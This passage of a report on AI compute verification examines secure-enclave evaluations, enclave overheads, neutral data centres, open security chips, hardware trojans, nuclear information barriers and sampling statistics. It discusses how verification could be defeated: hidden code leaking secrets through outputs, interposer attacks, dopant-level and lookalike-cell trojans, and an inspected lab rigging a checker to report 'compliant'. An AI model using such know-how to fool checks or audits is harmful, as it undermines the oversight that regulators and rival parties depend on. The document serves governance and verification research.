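An enclave can provide part of that confirmation. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of one of its own models. AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests. Each organisation kept its asset on its own servers and approved the evaluation code. Both assets then went over encrypted channels to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100.

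The run took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the evaluation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and agreeing to the computation. The pilot was designed to measure this, and Trask and colleagues conclude that future work should look for ways to shorten the approvals. Participants also found the technical detail heavy and asked for something like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

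Harack cites this pilot when he says that the approach "could be applied at scale today", but it is weak evidence for that claim. The pilot used five rows of data and a model that anyone can download, and neither side had a secret in the enclave. The researcher could also see the model's whole design, which a company would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also states that the pilot did not reach the main goal of having two organisations protect genuinely confidential assets.

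*Attestable Audits*, the Cambridge prototype on Amazon's enclaves, also used public material: a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and three standard benchmarks. Its useful addition is a way to stop a company from passing the audit with one model and serving another. After the test, the enclave publishes a signed record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a member of the public later uses the model, a second enclave checks that the model it has loaded matches the record.

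The paper describing the prototype also suggests running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. It notes that this would put the secret data in several enclaves, and a break of any one would expose it.

### The double-blind evaluation

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. It ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller and cheaper models, against unpublished test prompts inside an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model trained on benchmark questions to a student who has seen the exam paper. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models examined.

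In one of two evaluations, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other evaluation, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. The enclave was a confidential virtual machine on Google's cloud, with Intel's TDX and one H100.

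Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps.

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and its scoring code. The two confirm that they want to work together.

2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.

3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of the software it is running, and checks it.

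4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to build against. They can skip this where a standard interface will do.

5. Each party uploads its real assets and code, and may redact parts of the code.

6. Each party reads what it can of the other's code, along with an attestation that the redacted parts call only permitted functions. It then approves the code or refuses.

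7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on, or to both.

In any inspection with secret tests, hidden code might leak the other side's data. Steps 5 and 6 address this danger. Trask and colleagues observe that a proprietary program can be broken down into smaller and smaller functions until only basic operations remain, such as adding two arrays of numbers. These operations are too elementary to be secret, so the secret is in how the company combines them.

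The parties draw up an allow-list of functions from an open-source library such as PyTorch, leaving out any that can use a network or write data where it might leak. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the redacted lines call nothing else. The evaluator cannot see how the model works, but knows that the hidden code cannot send the evaluator's prompts anywhere. The company gets the same assurance about hidden scoring code.

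This clever solution covers the most obvious way to steal data. It does not stop hidden code from putting secrets in the result it is allowed to return, so the parties would still need to limit the output. In the AILuminate trial the output was large, because AVERI's staff decrypted the model's replies and graded them by hand. That suits a benchmark, but two laboratories that had agreed to exchange only "compliant" or "not compliant" would want a much smaller output.

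### Google's three roles

Trask and colleagues acknowledge how far the trial fell short of the design. Gemini's code relies on functions that exist only in Google's private libraries, and replacing them was too much engineering for the project. With AVERI's knowledge and agreement, some of the code therefore went into the enclave without anyone outside Google having inspected it or checked it against an allow-list.

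The operating system inside the enclave was a second difficulty. Google publishes its source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. An evaluator can confirm that the enclave runs the system Google released, but has to trust that the release matches the source. Google's own service also checked and signed the attestation.

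Google was thus the model's owner, the cloud host and the verifier. This posed little risk to its own secret, the model weights, which never left its infrastructure. The evaluators' prompts were at risk, because Google was not supposed to see them but owned the machine, built its operating system, supplied code that the evaluators could not read and vouched for the result. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its user as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker do not collude. The evaluators also had to assume that Google would not abuse any of its other roles.

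Google could have seen the test prompts only by deliberately attacking its own product, though it would have had several places to try. Isaac and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they say flatly that Google cannot see the prompts, but it is still much better than a promise not to keep logs. Most benchmark leaks are probably accidents in which somebody sweeps old prompts into a training set, and an enclave prevents such accidents well even if the host owns everything around it.

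A future trial could easily fix some of this by running on another company's cloud or by using Intel's service for verifying Google's enclaves, which became generally available in June 2026, two months before the announcement. The 2024 pilot was more independent, since Microsoft hosted it, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, for two other organisations. But nobody had a secret at stake in that pilot, so neither pilot combined real secrets with an independent host.

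In both pilots, human work took more time than computation. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck in 2026, much as in 2024. *Double Blind Evals* gives no scores, running times or number of prompts, and all its authors come from the organisations that took part. It is still good evidence that a large company's lawyers and security staff will agree to such an arrangement, which was far from certain before.

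### What the enclave costs in speed

Both pilots give the slowdown from a GPU enclave as less than 5%, but neither measured it. The 2026 paper's figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. Independent measurements range from almost no slowdown to a factor of about thirty, mostly because they cover different hardware and workloads.

On a GPU, the calculations run at close to full speed. The delay comes from encrypting every instruction and piece of data that passes between the GPU and the CPU. A larger model does more calculation per transfer, so it slows down proportionally less. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, timed models of three sizes on an H100 and found a slowdown of 28.5% for the smallest and less than 1% for the largest. The overhead rose again when the GPU handled 32 or more requests at once. An inspector working through a year of logs would probably use batches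 that large, so the figures for chat may slightly understate its slowdown.

Looking inside a model adds more overhead. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on enclaves rented out by Tinfoil, the authors' company. The test ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs with a UK AISI tool that copies out the model's internal activations as it works. Normally the CPU records the hundreds of instructions needed for each token, or fragment of a word, and replays them with a single command. The tool cannot work with a recording, so the CPU has to send every instruction separately, and encryption adds overhead to each one.

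In the detailed timings, turning the recording off made the model more than three times slower even without an enclave. That slowdown is much bigger than the one the enclave caused, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could avoid part of it.

The least favourable figures come from enclaves on ordinary CPUs. *Attestable Audits* ran 500 prompts from each benchmark in such an enclave and generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but judging by the prices in its results, that ratio is for a CPU with no enclave. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The researchers also had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the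 full model, so an audit of this kind measures a somewhat weaker model than the one customers use.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from such limits that large models do not fit into enclaves. Training a small image-recognition model entirely inside one took 210.7 seconds instead of 6.8.

| Source | Workload | Effect of the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 3-billion-parameter model, one H100, chat-sized batches | 28.5% slower |
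| Biderman and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter model, same conditions | 4.6% slower |
| Biderman and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter model, one H100, long inputs | under 1% slower |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, eight H200s, ordinary use | 6.7% slower |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, eight H200s, recording activations | 33.4% slower |
| *Attestable Audits* | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), CPU only | 2.2 times the cost of the same CPU without an enclave |
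| Jin and colleagues | Training a small image model | about 31 times as long |

With GPU enclaves, model size is largely no longer an obstacle to running a finished model. *Attestable Audits* noted in 2025 that confidential GPUs could not yet work together, but a year later Pour Demain ran a model nearly a hundred times the size of the Cambridge model on eight of them together. A slowdown of a third would hardly matter for a monthly inspection.

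Training differs from running the finished model because it spreads over thousands of chips and needs far more memory. Trask and colleagues list clusters of machines as their next step. According to the 2024 pilot, the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster might give away details of the model.

Jin and colleagues propose that the company train outside the enclave, on ordinary GPUs, and regularly commit to hashes of the intermediate results. The customer later picks random segments, and an enclave recomputes only those. For a model of 14 billion parameters, this made training 11% to 28% slower and produced at least 179 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples. If the company had tampered with 100 of 1,000 segments and the customer checked ten, the customer would have about a 65% chance of catching it. The method could show two laboratories that a declared training run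 went as described, but it would not reveal an undeclared run.

### Friendly participants

No one in these trials tried to steal the other side's data or forge a result. The participants had agreed to cooperate, and when they could not check something, such as Gemini's private code, they discussed it and went ahead. The trials therefore tested whether the software runs and whether two organisations can agree on what to run.

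When the papers discuss attackers, they assume that enclaves work as designed. *Attestable Audits* includes people with physical access among its adversaries and says memory encryption keeps the data from them. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. The interposer attacks of October 2025 are strong evidence against both statements, and they required no help from a chipmaker.

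Harack's own limit is sensible. He says it "might be foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China if either tried hard to break today's enclaves. But it is hard to decide which secrets fall below that limit. He puts commercial models there, yet a foreign intelligence service would also very much like to have the weights of a leading model. How much protection the weights need depends on who wants them, which the owner may not know.

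A company can avoid most of this risk by keeping the enclave in its own data centre, as Google did. The weights are about as safe as they were before, and the evaluator's prompts are safer than they would be in the company's ordinary systems. The case for starting now is most convincing for this arrangement. It suits an inspection between rivals less well, because the inspected laboratory would hold the machine that reports on it, with plenty of time to tamper with the hardware and a strong reason to make it report "compliant".

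## The case for building auditable enclave hardware first

Some researchers think enclaves are the right basis for inspections between rival states, but that no state should rely on them until both sides can check the hardware. Gloria Z hopes paying customers will finance much of the software, but considers today's chips unacceptably weak for a treaty. The inspected side would have physical control of the chips, perhaps even before installation, and its government might have influence over the company that made them. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably can't depend only on vendors from one country. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so China would have the most reason to object.

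Gloria Z thinks the approach is still worth pursuing despite these weaknesses. Bugs and side channels should become rarer after years of attack and repair, and developing open chip designs mostly takes money and determination. Two harder problems have no settled solution: proving that a data centre has declared all its work, and replacing the vendor as the party that creates or certifies each chip's key.

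Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, put more weight on the building that houses the chip. They doubt that anyone can fully check an advanced chip once it leaves the factory, so they look for an arrangement that would make tampering very hard to hide.

### A data centre that both sides control

Harack and colleagues start from an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing, in which a party can keep its computations secret from everyone else and later prove exactly and completely what it computed. No existing system achieves this, but they think a few years of serious work could produce a good approximation. In that approximation, the inspected party does its AI work in its own data centre. The check happens in a neutral data centre, which a third country or an international body runs and both sides inspect and guard.

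If the two laboratories were in rival countries, an inspection would run roughly as follows.

1. Inspectors from both sides examine the hardware in the inspected laboratory's data centre and confirm that it has no hidden connections to the outside. Cameras and other sensors keep watch after they leave.

2. While a model trains there, the hardware produces commitments to the code, the inputs and the outputs. The rival stores these hashes.

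3. Later, the laboratory sends the data to the neutral data centre, encrypted so that only the machine doing the check can open it.

4. The machine hashes the data and compares the result with the stored commitments. Logs that the laboratory has edited since the training run will not match.

5. The rival loads its secret tests. Both sides have already read the inspector's code, which now runs in an enclave.

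6. Both sides receive the result, and the machine deletes the data.

This arrangement removes the main weakness of an enclave in the inspected laboratory's building. The laboratory still owns the machines that did the training, but it never has unsupervised access to the machine that gives the answer.

The whole check now depends on the commitments in step 2. An enclave could produce them, or a device on the network cables could hash all traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a device for the cables that enter and leave a data centre. Harack and colleagues point out that with the network method, only the neutral building strictly needs enclaves. The two states would then have to audit one small cluster instead of every AI chip they own.

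The parties could go further and make the check a condition of using the model. Hardware would encrypt the finished model with one key from each side, and the laboratory could not open its own copy until the rival released its key. A laboratory that cheated might lose a model it had spent a fortune to train. But the rival could also withhold its key for its own advantage, and many governments would probably refuse to give a rival that power.

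Harack and colleagues admit that the scheme doesn't work well for models that use the internet, which can move data in and out as they run. AI agents now do much of their work online. The scheme also can't reveal anything about a secret data centre elsewhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the same limit for a related proposal to attach secure processors to AI chips.

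### Guards, cameras and sealed boxes

Joint guarding is meant to stop anyone from attaching an interposer or swapping a machine. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave the neutral building unless both sides agreed. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device inside if the other attacked.

The host country could still seize the building by force. Harack and colleagues would therefore choose a host that is not closely aligned with either side, and perhaps use several sites in different countries so that no host could threaten to shut the system down. A modest precedent is Estonia, which according to ComplexDiscovery agreed in 2017 to keep its population register and other state records in a Luxembourg data centre, with protections in the spirit of diplomatic law. But Estonia and Luxembourg are allies, and the data centre did not have to protect two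 rivals' secrets from each other.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining chip attestations with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. Aarne says much of the technology exists as separate pieces but still needs research and precise standards that an agreement could cite.

The sensors can leak secrets. Harack and colleagues cite work in which a GPU's power use, measured a thousand times a second, revealed data even with confidential computing switched on. Coarse averages would be safer. Cutting the building off from all networks would also help, but then the people monitoring it from outside would lose their signal. If a human assessor inside had to settle a doubtful case, they could report one bit. Harack and colleagues suggest that a flag visible from far away might be enough.

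A tamper-evident enclosure applies the same idea to a single machine. It must show afterwards that somebody got in, even if it can't keep them out. For example, a designer can wrap a server in a material whose tiny irregularities act as a fingerprint, which changes if someone drills through it. The machine can also answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which leaves little time for tampering. For military computers, whose location may be secret, Harack and colleagues suggest sealing inspected machines in a shipping container that the owner can take anywhere, as long as the machines keep answering the challenges.

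AI chips fail often, so a chip going silent is weak evidence of tampering, and every repair needs an inspector or a trip back to the inspection site. Harack and colleagues also think it would be very difficult to build an enclosure that could withstand a state with plenty of time and money. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists suitable server enclosures among the things that somebody still has to design and manufacture.

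### Open designs for security chips

Guards cannot see a flaw inside a chip, and proprietary designs make it hard for outsiders to look for one. Open silicon, whose published design anyone can study, would remove that obstacle. Gloria Z expects open silicon to become a public good like cryptography and the Linux kernel, which did so partly because parties that distrusted each other had to share them.

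The best-known project is OpenTitan, a small security chip that holds keys and checks a machine's firmware at start-up. According to a presentation published by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, the project began in about 2018 as a way to keep buying off-the-shelf equipment without lowering security standards. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) reports that the stand-alone version now ships in Chromebooks and that a second version can be built into larger chips. The next generation will add hardware protection against memory errors and cryptography that should withstand quantum computers.

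Caliptra is closer to what an inspection needs, because it is designed to go inside data-centre processors. In *Caliptra*, an early account of the project, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to eventually require it in the chips they buy. A Microsoft engineer said in it that the team wanted to keep Caliptra "very clean and lean", because security modules tend to grow until they become insecure. In June 2026, Gloria Z counted Caliptra among the established open projects.

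Both projects make only a small part of the machine open to inspection. That part can protect the keys and show which firmware started, but the circuits that isolate an enclave and encrypt its memory are in the main processor, whose design is secret. Flashbots, a research group that wants better enclaves for financial software, notes that small security chips already give stronger guarantees than commercial enclaves but are too slow and limited to replace them.

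Some projects are trying to fill the gap. lowRISC and its partners are developing an open-source secure enclave with British government support, by which they mean a protected unit inside a larger chip that runs code and stores secrets such as passwords. This is still much less than a confidential virtual machine. Project Sovereign, which Foresight Institute's *Sudo ML* (2026) lists among its grantees, is more ambitious. It aims to make chips that users can verify for themselves, including for AI.

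### Keys that nobody at the factory chose

An open design would not help much if the manufacturer kept a copy of each chip's secret key, because the manufacturer could then sign false attestations without the chip. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids this by deriving the key from small manufacturing differences between chips. For instance, the same memory cell may tend to start up as 0 on one chip and as 1 on another. Each time the chip is switched on, it reads this pattern, corrects the few cells that have changed, and derives its key from the result. The manufacturer does not choose the key, and the chip does not store it while the power is off.

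PUFs are essential for avoiding trust in the manufacturer, according to *Trustless TEE update. August 24*, which describes a Flashbots project. But even with PUFs, someone has to certify that a public key belongs to a genuine chip, and a dishonest manufacturer could certify a key it had generated on an ordinary computer.

In a jointly guarded building, the two sides might do without the certificate by switching on each chip together and recording its public key themselves. They would still have to inspect the chip to check that the circuit was a real PUF and not a stored secret disguised as one.

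Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) are already on sale. A headline in Design & Reuse's *Announcing OpenTitan, the First Transparent Silicon Root of Trust* describes one company's PUF as fully compatible with OpenTitan. However, Harack and colleagues say serious questions remain about the security of keys kept on chips, including those from PUFs.

### Memory encryption that never repeats

The repeating ciphertexts of today's server chips are part of what makes interposers dangerous, and an attacker who can write to the memory may also be able to restore an old copy. The usual solution in computer security is to give each line of memory a counter that goes up with every write:

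ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, counter, data)

The ciphertext now changes even if the data does not. The chip also stores a check value computed from the data, the address and the counter. An attacker could still restore the old data, counter and check value together. To prevent this, the chip combines the counters in a tree of hashes and keeps the top of the tree inside the processor. An interposer cannot reach it there, so old memory fails the check.

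Intel's first SGX enclaves worked much like this, using an integrity tree to check data read from memory. The tree takes up memory, and checking a single read may require several more, which is one reason those enclaves were so small. Intel dropped the tree when it made its server enclaves larger. Bringing it back would be one of what Gloria Z calls "designs trading performance for security", which mainly need someone to pay for them.

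Full protection may take a while to arrive, because neither AMD nor Intel has committed to defending its enclaves against interposers. It would be easiest to provide for an inspector simple enough to run in a small enclave.

### Does the chip match the design?

The obvious objection to open silicon is that a published design does not prove what the factory made. *Trustless TEE update. August 24* says that many supposedly open projects publish only their hardware description code, the text from which design software generates the circuit. Inspectors cannot compare this code directly with a finished chip. They would need the layout files, which give the position of every shape on the chip. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a chip might contain a genuine open security module as a decoy, with no real control over the rest of the chip.

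They propose inspecting the insides of randomly chosen chips. Technicians strip away one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout. They then reconstruct the circuit from the layout to confirm that it matches the published design. Chip companies already use these methods in failure investigations and patent disputes. To save time, technicians could strip several copies to different depths at once, or examine only the security module. However, Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with its design code as an open research problem.

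Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* raises the question of why a user should believe whoever carries out the analysis. This is a bigger problem for ordinary customers than for two states, since each state could scan its own sample.

Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about the method because it destroys the chips it examines, and there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical. How much this matters depends on how many bad chips a cheater needs. A random sample of 30 chips would include a bad one about 96% of the time if the cheater needed a back door in a tenth of a large batch, but only 3% of the time if one chip in a thousand were enough.

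One back door might well be enough in a neutral data centre, which would have few machines and handle everyone's secrets. But a back door that leaks data also needs a way to get the data out of the building, and both sides would be guarding the exits. A back door that makes the inspection software answer "compliant" is harder to deal with because it doesn't need to get any data out. The parties could run each inspection on chips from different makers and compare the answers, much as *Attestable Audits* suggests for commercial enclaves. The extra copies of the data are less of a risk if all the machines are in the same guarded building.

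The two sides could also make the chips together. Harack and colleagues think the makers of the most advanced chips would resist this fiercely to protect their trade secrets, but that it could work in factories using older technology. Such factories can make network devices and sensors. *Open Se Cura* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a working security chip made with open design tools at 16 nanometres, well behind the leading edge. Nobody could make a competitive AI chip this way, so a fully auditable inspector would be slow.

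### How long it would take

The available estimates of time and cost vary enormously, mostly according to how much of the AI chip itself has to change.

| What has to be built | Time or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration device for hashing a data centre's traffic | A small team of engineers for a few months, and fairly cheap parts | Cankaya and colleagues |
| New checking devices outside the AI chip | Perhaps only several months | Harack and colleagues |
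| Open-source secure enclave | First stage due in March 2026, project due to end in March 2028 | lowRISC |
| New security feature inside AI chips | Several years, including the time to replace older chips | Harack and colleagues |
| Replacement of 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each | $120 billion | Baker and colleagues |

The neutral data centre is hard to place on this scale. In 2025, Harack and colleagues thought construction could begin immediately, but they also said that some of its security problems had no publicly known robust solution and that no civilian AI data centre was believed able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that agreeing on trustworthy hardware for such a building might take years of collaboration, but adds that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even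 if the AI chips were insecure.

If so, the two states could open the building with commercial chips and replace them as better designs appeared, rather than wait for auditable ones. In the meantime they would rely mostly on guards, walls and network devices, and they might reasonably ask how much the enclave added.

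## The case for doing without a chip both sides trust

Two states that already guard a building together may not need an enclave inside it. Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI. In his 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, he argues that rival states will not come to trust the same complex chip, and that researchers should mostly stop trying to build one for them. The paper lists any processor that a state did not make and assemble at home as "always untrusted, even if inspected", which excludes even a chip from a factory the two states ran together. He proposes that each side trust only its own computers and use them to check the other side's.

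Cankaya is at the pessimistic end of a wide range of opinion. He bases his view on research into hidden changes to chips and on the history of nuclear arms control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports no consensus on whether mechanisms built into AI hardware could ever support verification between states. The most optimistic experts expect such mechanisms to be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think this is impossible.

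### Trojans that leave the wiring alone

A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a chip that makes it misbehave. Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to make transistors work. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed that a factory could sabotage a circuit by changing only the dopants in its existing transistors. The wiring stays the same, so an inspector who photographs it and compares it with a chip known to be good will find nothing wrong. They tried the method on a circuit derived from the random number generator in an Intel processor. An enclave that took its keys from a sabotaged generator could still attest normally, even though its keys were easy to guess.

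Cankaya overstates the difficulty of detecting such a change by calling it "nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy". In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues took apart a chip that hid its circuits in the same way, and could tell all the dopant combinations apart under an electron microscope. They had to photograph a deeper layer than usual, which can take up to 16 times as many images.

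A newer result supports him better. Engineers build most digital circuits from a library of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared microscope images of the cells in four libraries, for manufacturing processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every library they found cells that looked identical or nearly identical but had different functions. In most of these pairs, one cell gives a 1 where the other gives a 0. A single person with access to the design files on their way to production could swap one for the other. Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to design a back door for Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses, which would let a program gain privileges it should not have.

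The 28-nanometre library had the most lookalikes, which is a bad sign for AI chips, whose features are much smaller. Designers can identify the lookalikes in advance and leave them out, with almost no effect on the chip's area or speed, and two states building a small open security chip should do so. Leaving them out doesn't help against a factory that the other side fully controls, because that factory could change the dopants as well. Dorschel and colleagues expect that photographing the dopants across a whole chip would be extremely expensive.

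Trojans therefore mainly make trust in a chip difficult to establish, rather than impossible. Publicly known examples also come mostly from laboratories, and Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported one in practice.

### Thirty years of information barriers

The nuclear history is more discouraging, because arms control researchers failed to agree on much simpler computers. They needed to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead. Measuring the warhead's radiation would confirm this, but would also reveal secrets of the design. An information barrier measures the radiation and shows only a pass or a fail, so it is an answer-only inspector for warheads. The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspecting party has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it.

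*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews past attempts to build warhead inspection systems. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began work on one of the first, CIVET, in the late 1980s. For a joint project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, American researchers later built a system that measured six properties of an object and needed five computers. Its successor ran Windows XP. Sandia National Laboratories instead compared each warhead with a recording from one that both sides accepted as genuine, which meant storing a secret recording safely. Kütt and Glaser conclude that in thirty years no system has satisfied both the host and the inspecting party, and they blame a lack of trust in the electronics.

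Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes an explanation of why it is hard for both sides to trust the same device. A host that owns the weapon, builds the device and controls the room can make "a machine that always gives you a green light". If the inspecting party builds the device, the host has to worry about a hidden recorder. And once the device has measured a warhead, the host will not want anyone to take it away for examination.

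The United Kingdom and Norway began designing a device together in 2007 to try to solve this. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the result. Each country built a prototype from the joint design, using ordinary commercial parts. The device showed a green or red light and then deleted its data. It was modular, so the inspecting party could ask the host to swap some modules before a measurement, and could then take apart the ones removed. After the measurement, the inspecting party could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which is the one it would most want to see. Both prototypes worked in a 2009 exercise that used radioactive cobalt in place of a weapon, but the exercise skipped authenticating the equipment that the host supplied.

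By 2015 the device could tell whether a plutonium sample contained more than an agreed proportion of one isotope, and the team had tested it on real plutonium in Scotland. They had also written the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in low-level code, to learn which was easier to check. Norway and the United Kingdom are allies, and the whole device fits on a few circuit boards, yet their report *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still calls it a "research tool" and describes authentication as elaborate and slow.

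People can also disagree about who does the checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a host team that expected an equal part in authenticating the equipment. The monitoring team found the host team's questions "intrusive and controlling", and when the monitors refused to answer, the hosts began to doubt their sincerity.

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, the 1970s processor used in the Apple II. It has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped them all. Nobody making the chip in the 1970s could have planted a trojan against an inspection that nobody had yet thought of. In tests with small radioactive sources, the device took two to three minutes per measurement and clearly separated the valid object from one with a slightly different spectrum, over 150 measurements of each. The two sides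 would still have to confirm that the chip dates from that period. The 6502 also runs at only one megahertz, which is fast enough to add up a radiation spectrum but far too slow to run a language model.

This history is good evidence that trust in electronics is hard to build, but I don't think it proves that nobody can build it. No treaty depended on these devices. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed inspectors to take only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A few small research projects with no deadline might have failed even if the problem was solvable.

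### Each side brings its own computer

Cankaya wants both sides to inspect only the connections between computers, which can be very simple. An optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. It contains no electronics, and a microscope is enough to check it. A one-way link, or data diode, can have a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the other.

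The inspecting party first installs a tap to record traffic on the cables that carry requests and replies in and out of a group of AI servers. The tap is much like the one that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues proposed for whole data centres. It hashes everything that passes and sends out only the hashes. It does not interpret the traffic, and its logic is fixed, so nobody can reprogram it.

The inspected party has no reason to trust this tap, so a splitter gives it a copy of whatever the tap sends. The inspected party computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light, so the inspected party passes the signal through a relay that turns the light into electricity and back again and changes the timing. The inspecting party has no reason to trust the relay, so another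 splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the tap for comparison.

The inspected party stores the traffic and a list of what each part of it was. Later, the inspecting party chooses some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link. The inspected party must then produce the data those hashes were computed from. If any of the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the inspected party fails the challenge.

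The data goes into a sealed room inside the inspected party's own data centre, so secrets never leave the building, whereas the neutral data centre receives them in encrypted form. The room holds at least three groups of computers with different hardware and software. The inspected party trusts one group, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third country trusts a third. Each group repeats the original calculation to confirm that the declared model produced the declared output, and then runs the inspection software. An answer leaves the room only if all the groups agree, and it passes through a splitter so that both sides see it.

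The inspected party would have to corrupt both its rival's machine and the third country's machine at the same time to forge a "compliant" answer. The inspecting party could steal data only by getting it past a connection that the inspected party was watching. The scheme resembles running one inspector on several vendors' enclaves, but it does not depend on remote attestation.

The inspecting party can also re-examine the stored records later with better software, so a cheater would have to fool today's inspector and guess what a future one might notice. Cankaya hopes that existing suppliers could provide the equipment in weeks or months, and that it would cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the whole system.

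### What 300 clean checks can show

Repeating every calculation would take an enormous amount of computing, so the inspecting party checks a random sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the recorded work breaks the agreement, and that a check always recognises a violation when it meets one. The chance that *n* checks find at least one violation is

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the work were in violation, the probability that 300 checks would all come back clean would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean checks, the inspecting party can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violating share is below about 1%. For any large number of clean checks, the limit at the same confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of checks.

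| Clean checks | Violating share ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of catching a violating share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

The size of the data centre does not appear in the formula, so a sample of 300 is as informative about a huge data centre as about a small one. The method therefore needs few checks, but a small percentage of a huge number of requests is still a lot. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day, and one per cent of that is 170 million. Even 10,000 clean checks a day would leave room for about 5 million forbidden requests.

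Whether sampling is acceptable depends on the rule being checked. It should work well against a violation that takes up much of a data centre's time, but badly against a state that uses a permitted model a hundred times a day to plan cyberattacks. With 10,000 random checks a day on that fleet, the chance of picking at least one of those requests in a year is about 2%. Cankaya says the forbidden use of a permitted model is the hardest violation to catch, and his sampling would usually miss it unless it was common. The inspecting party could aim its checks at suspicious entries in the list, but the inspected party writes the list and could make those entries look ordinary.

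The inspector also has to recognise the violations it reads. If it notices only half of them, 300 clean checks rule out a violating share above about 2% instead of 1%. The formula covers only work that the taps recorded, so a secret data centre would escape this scheme too.

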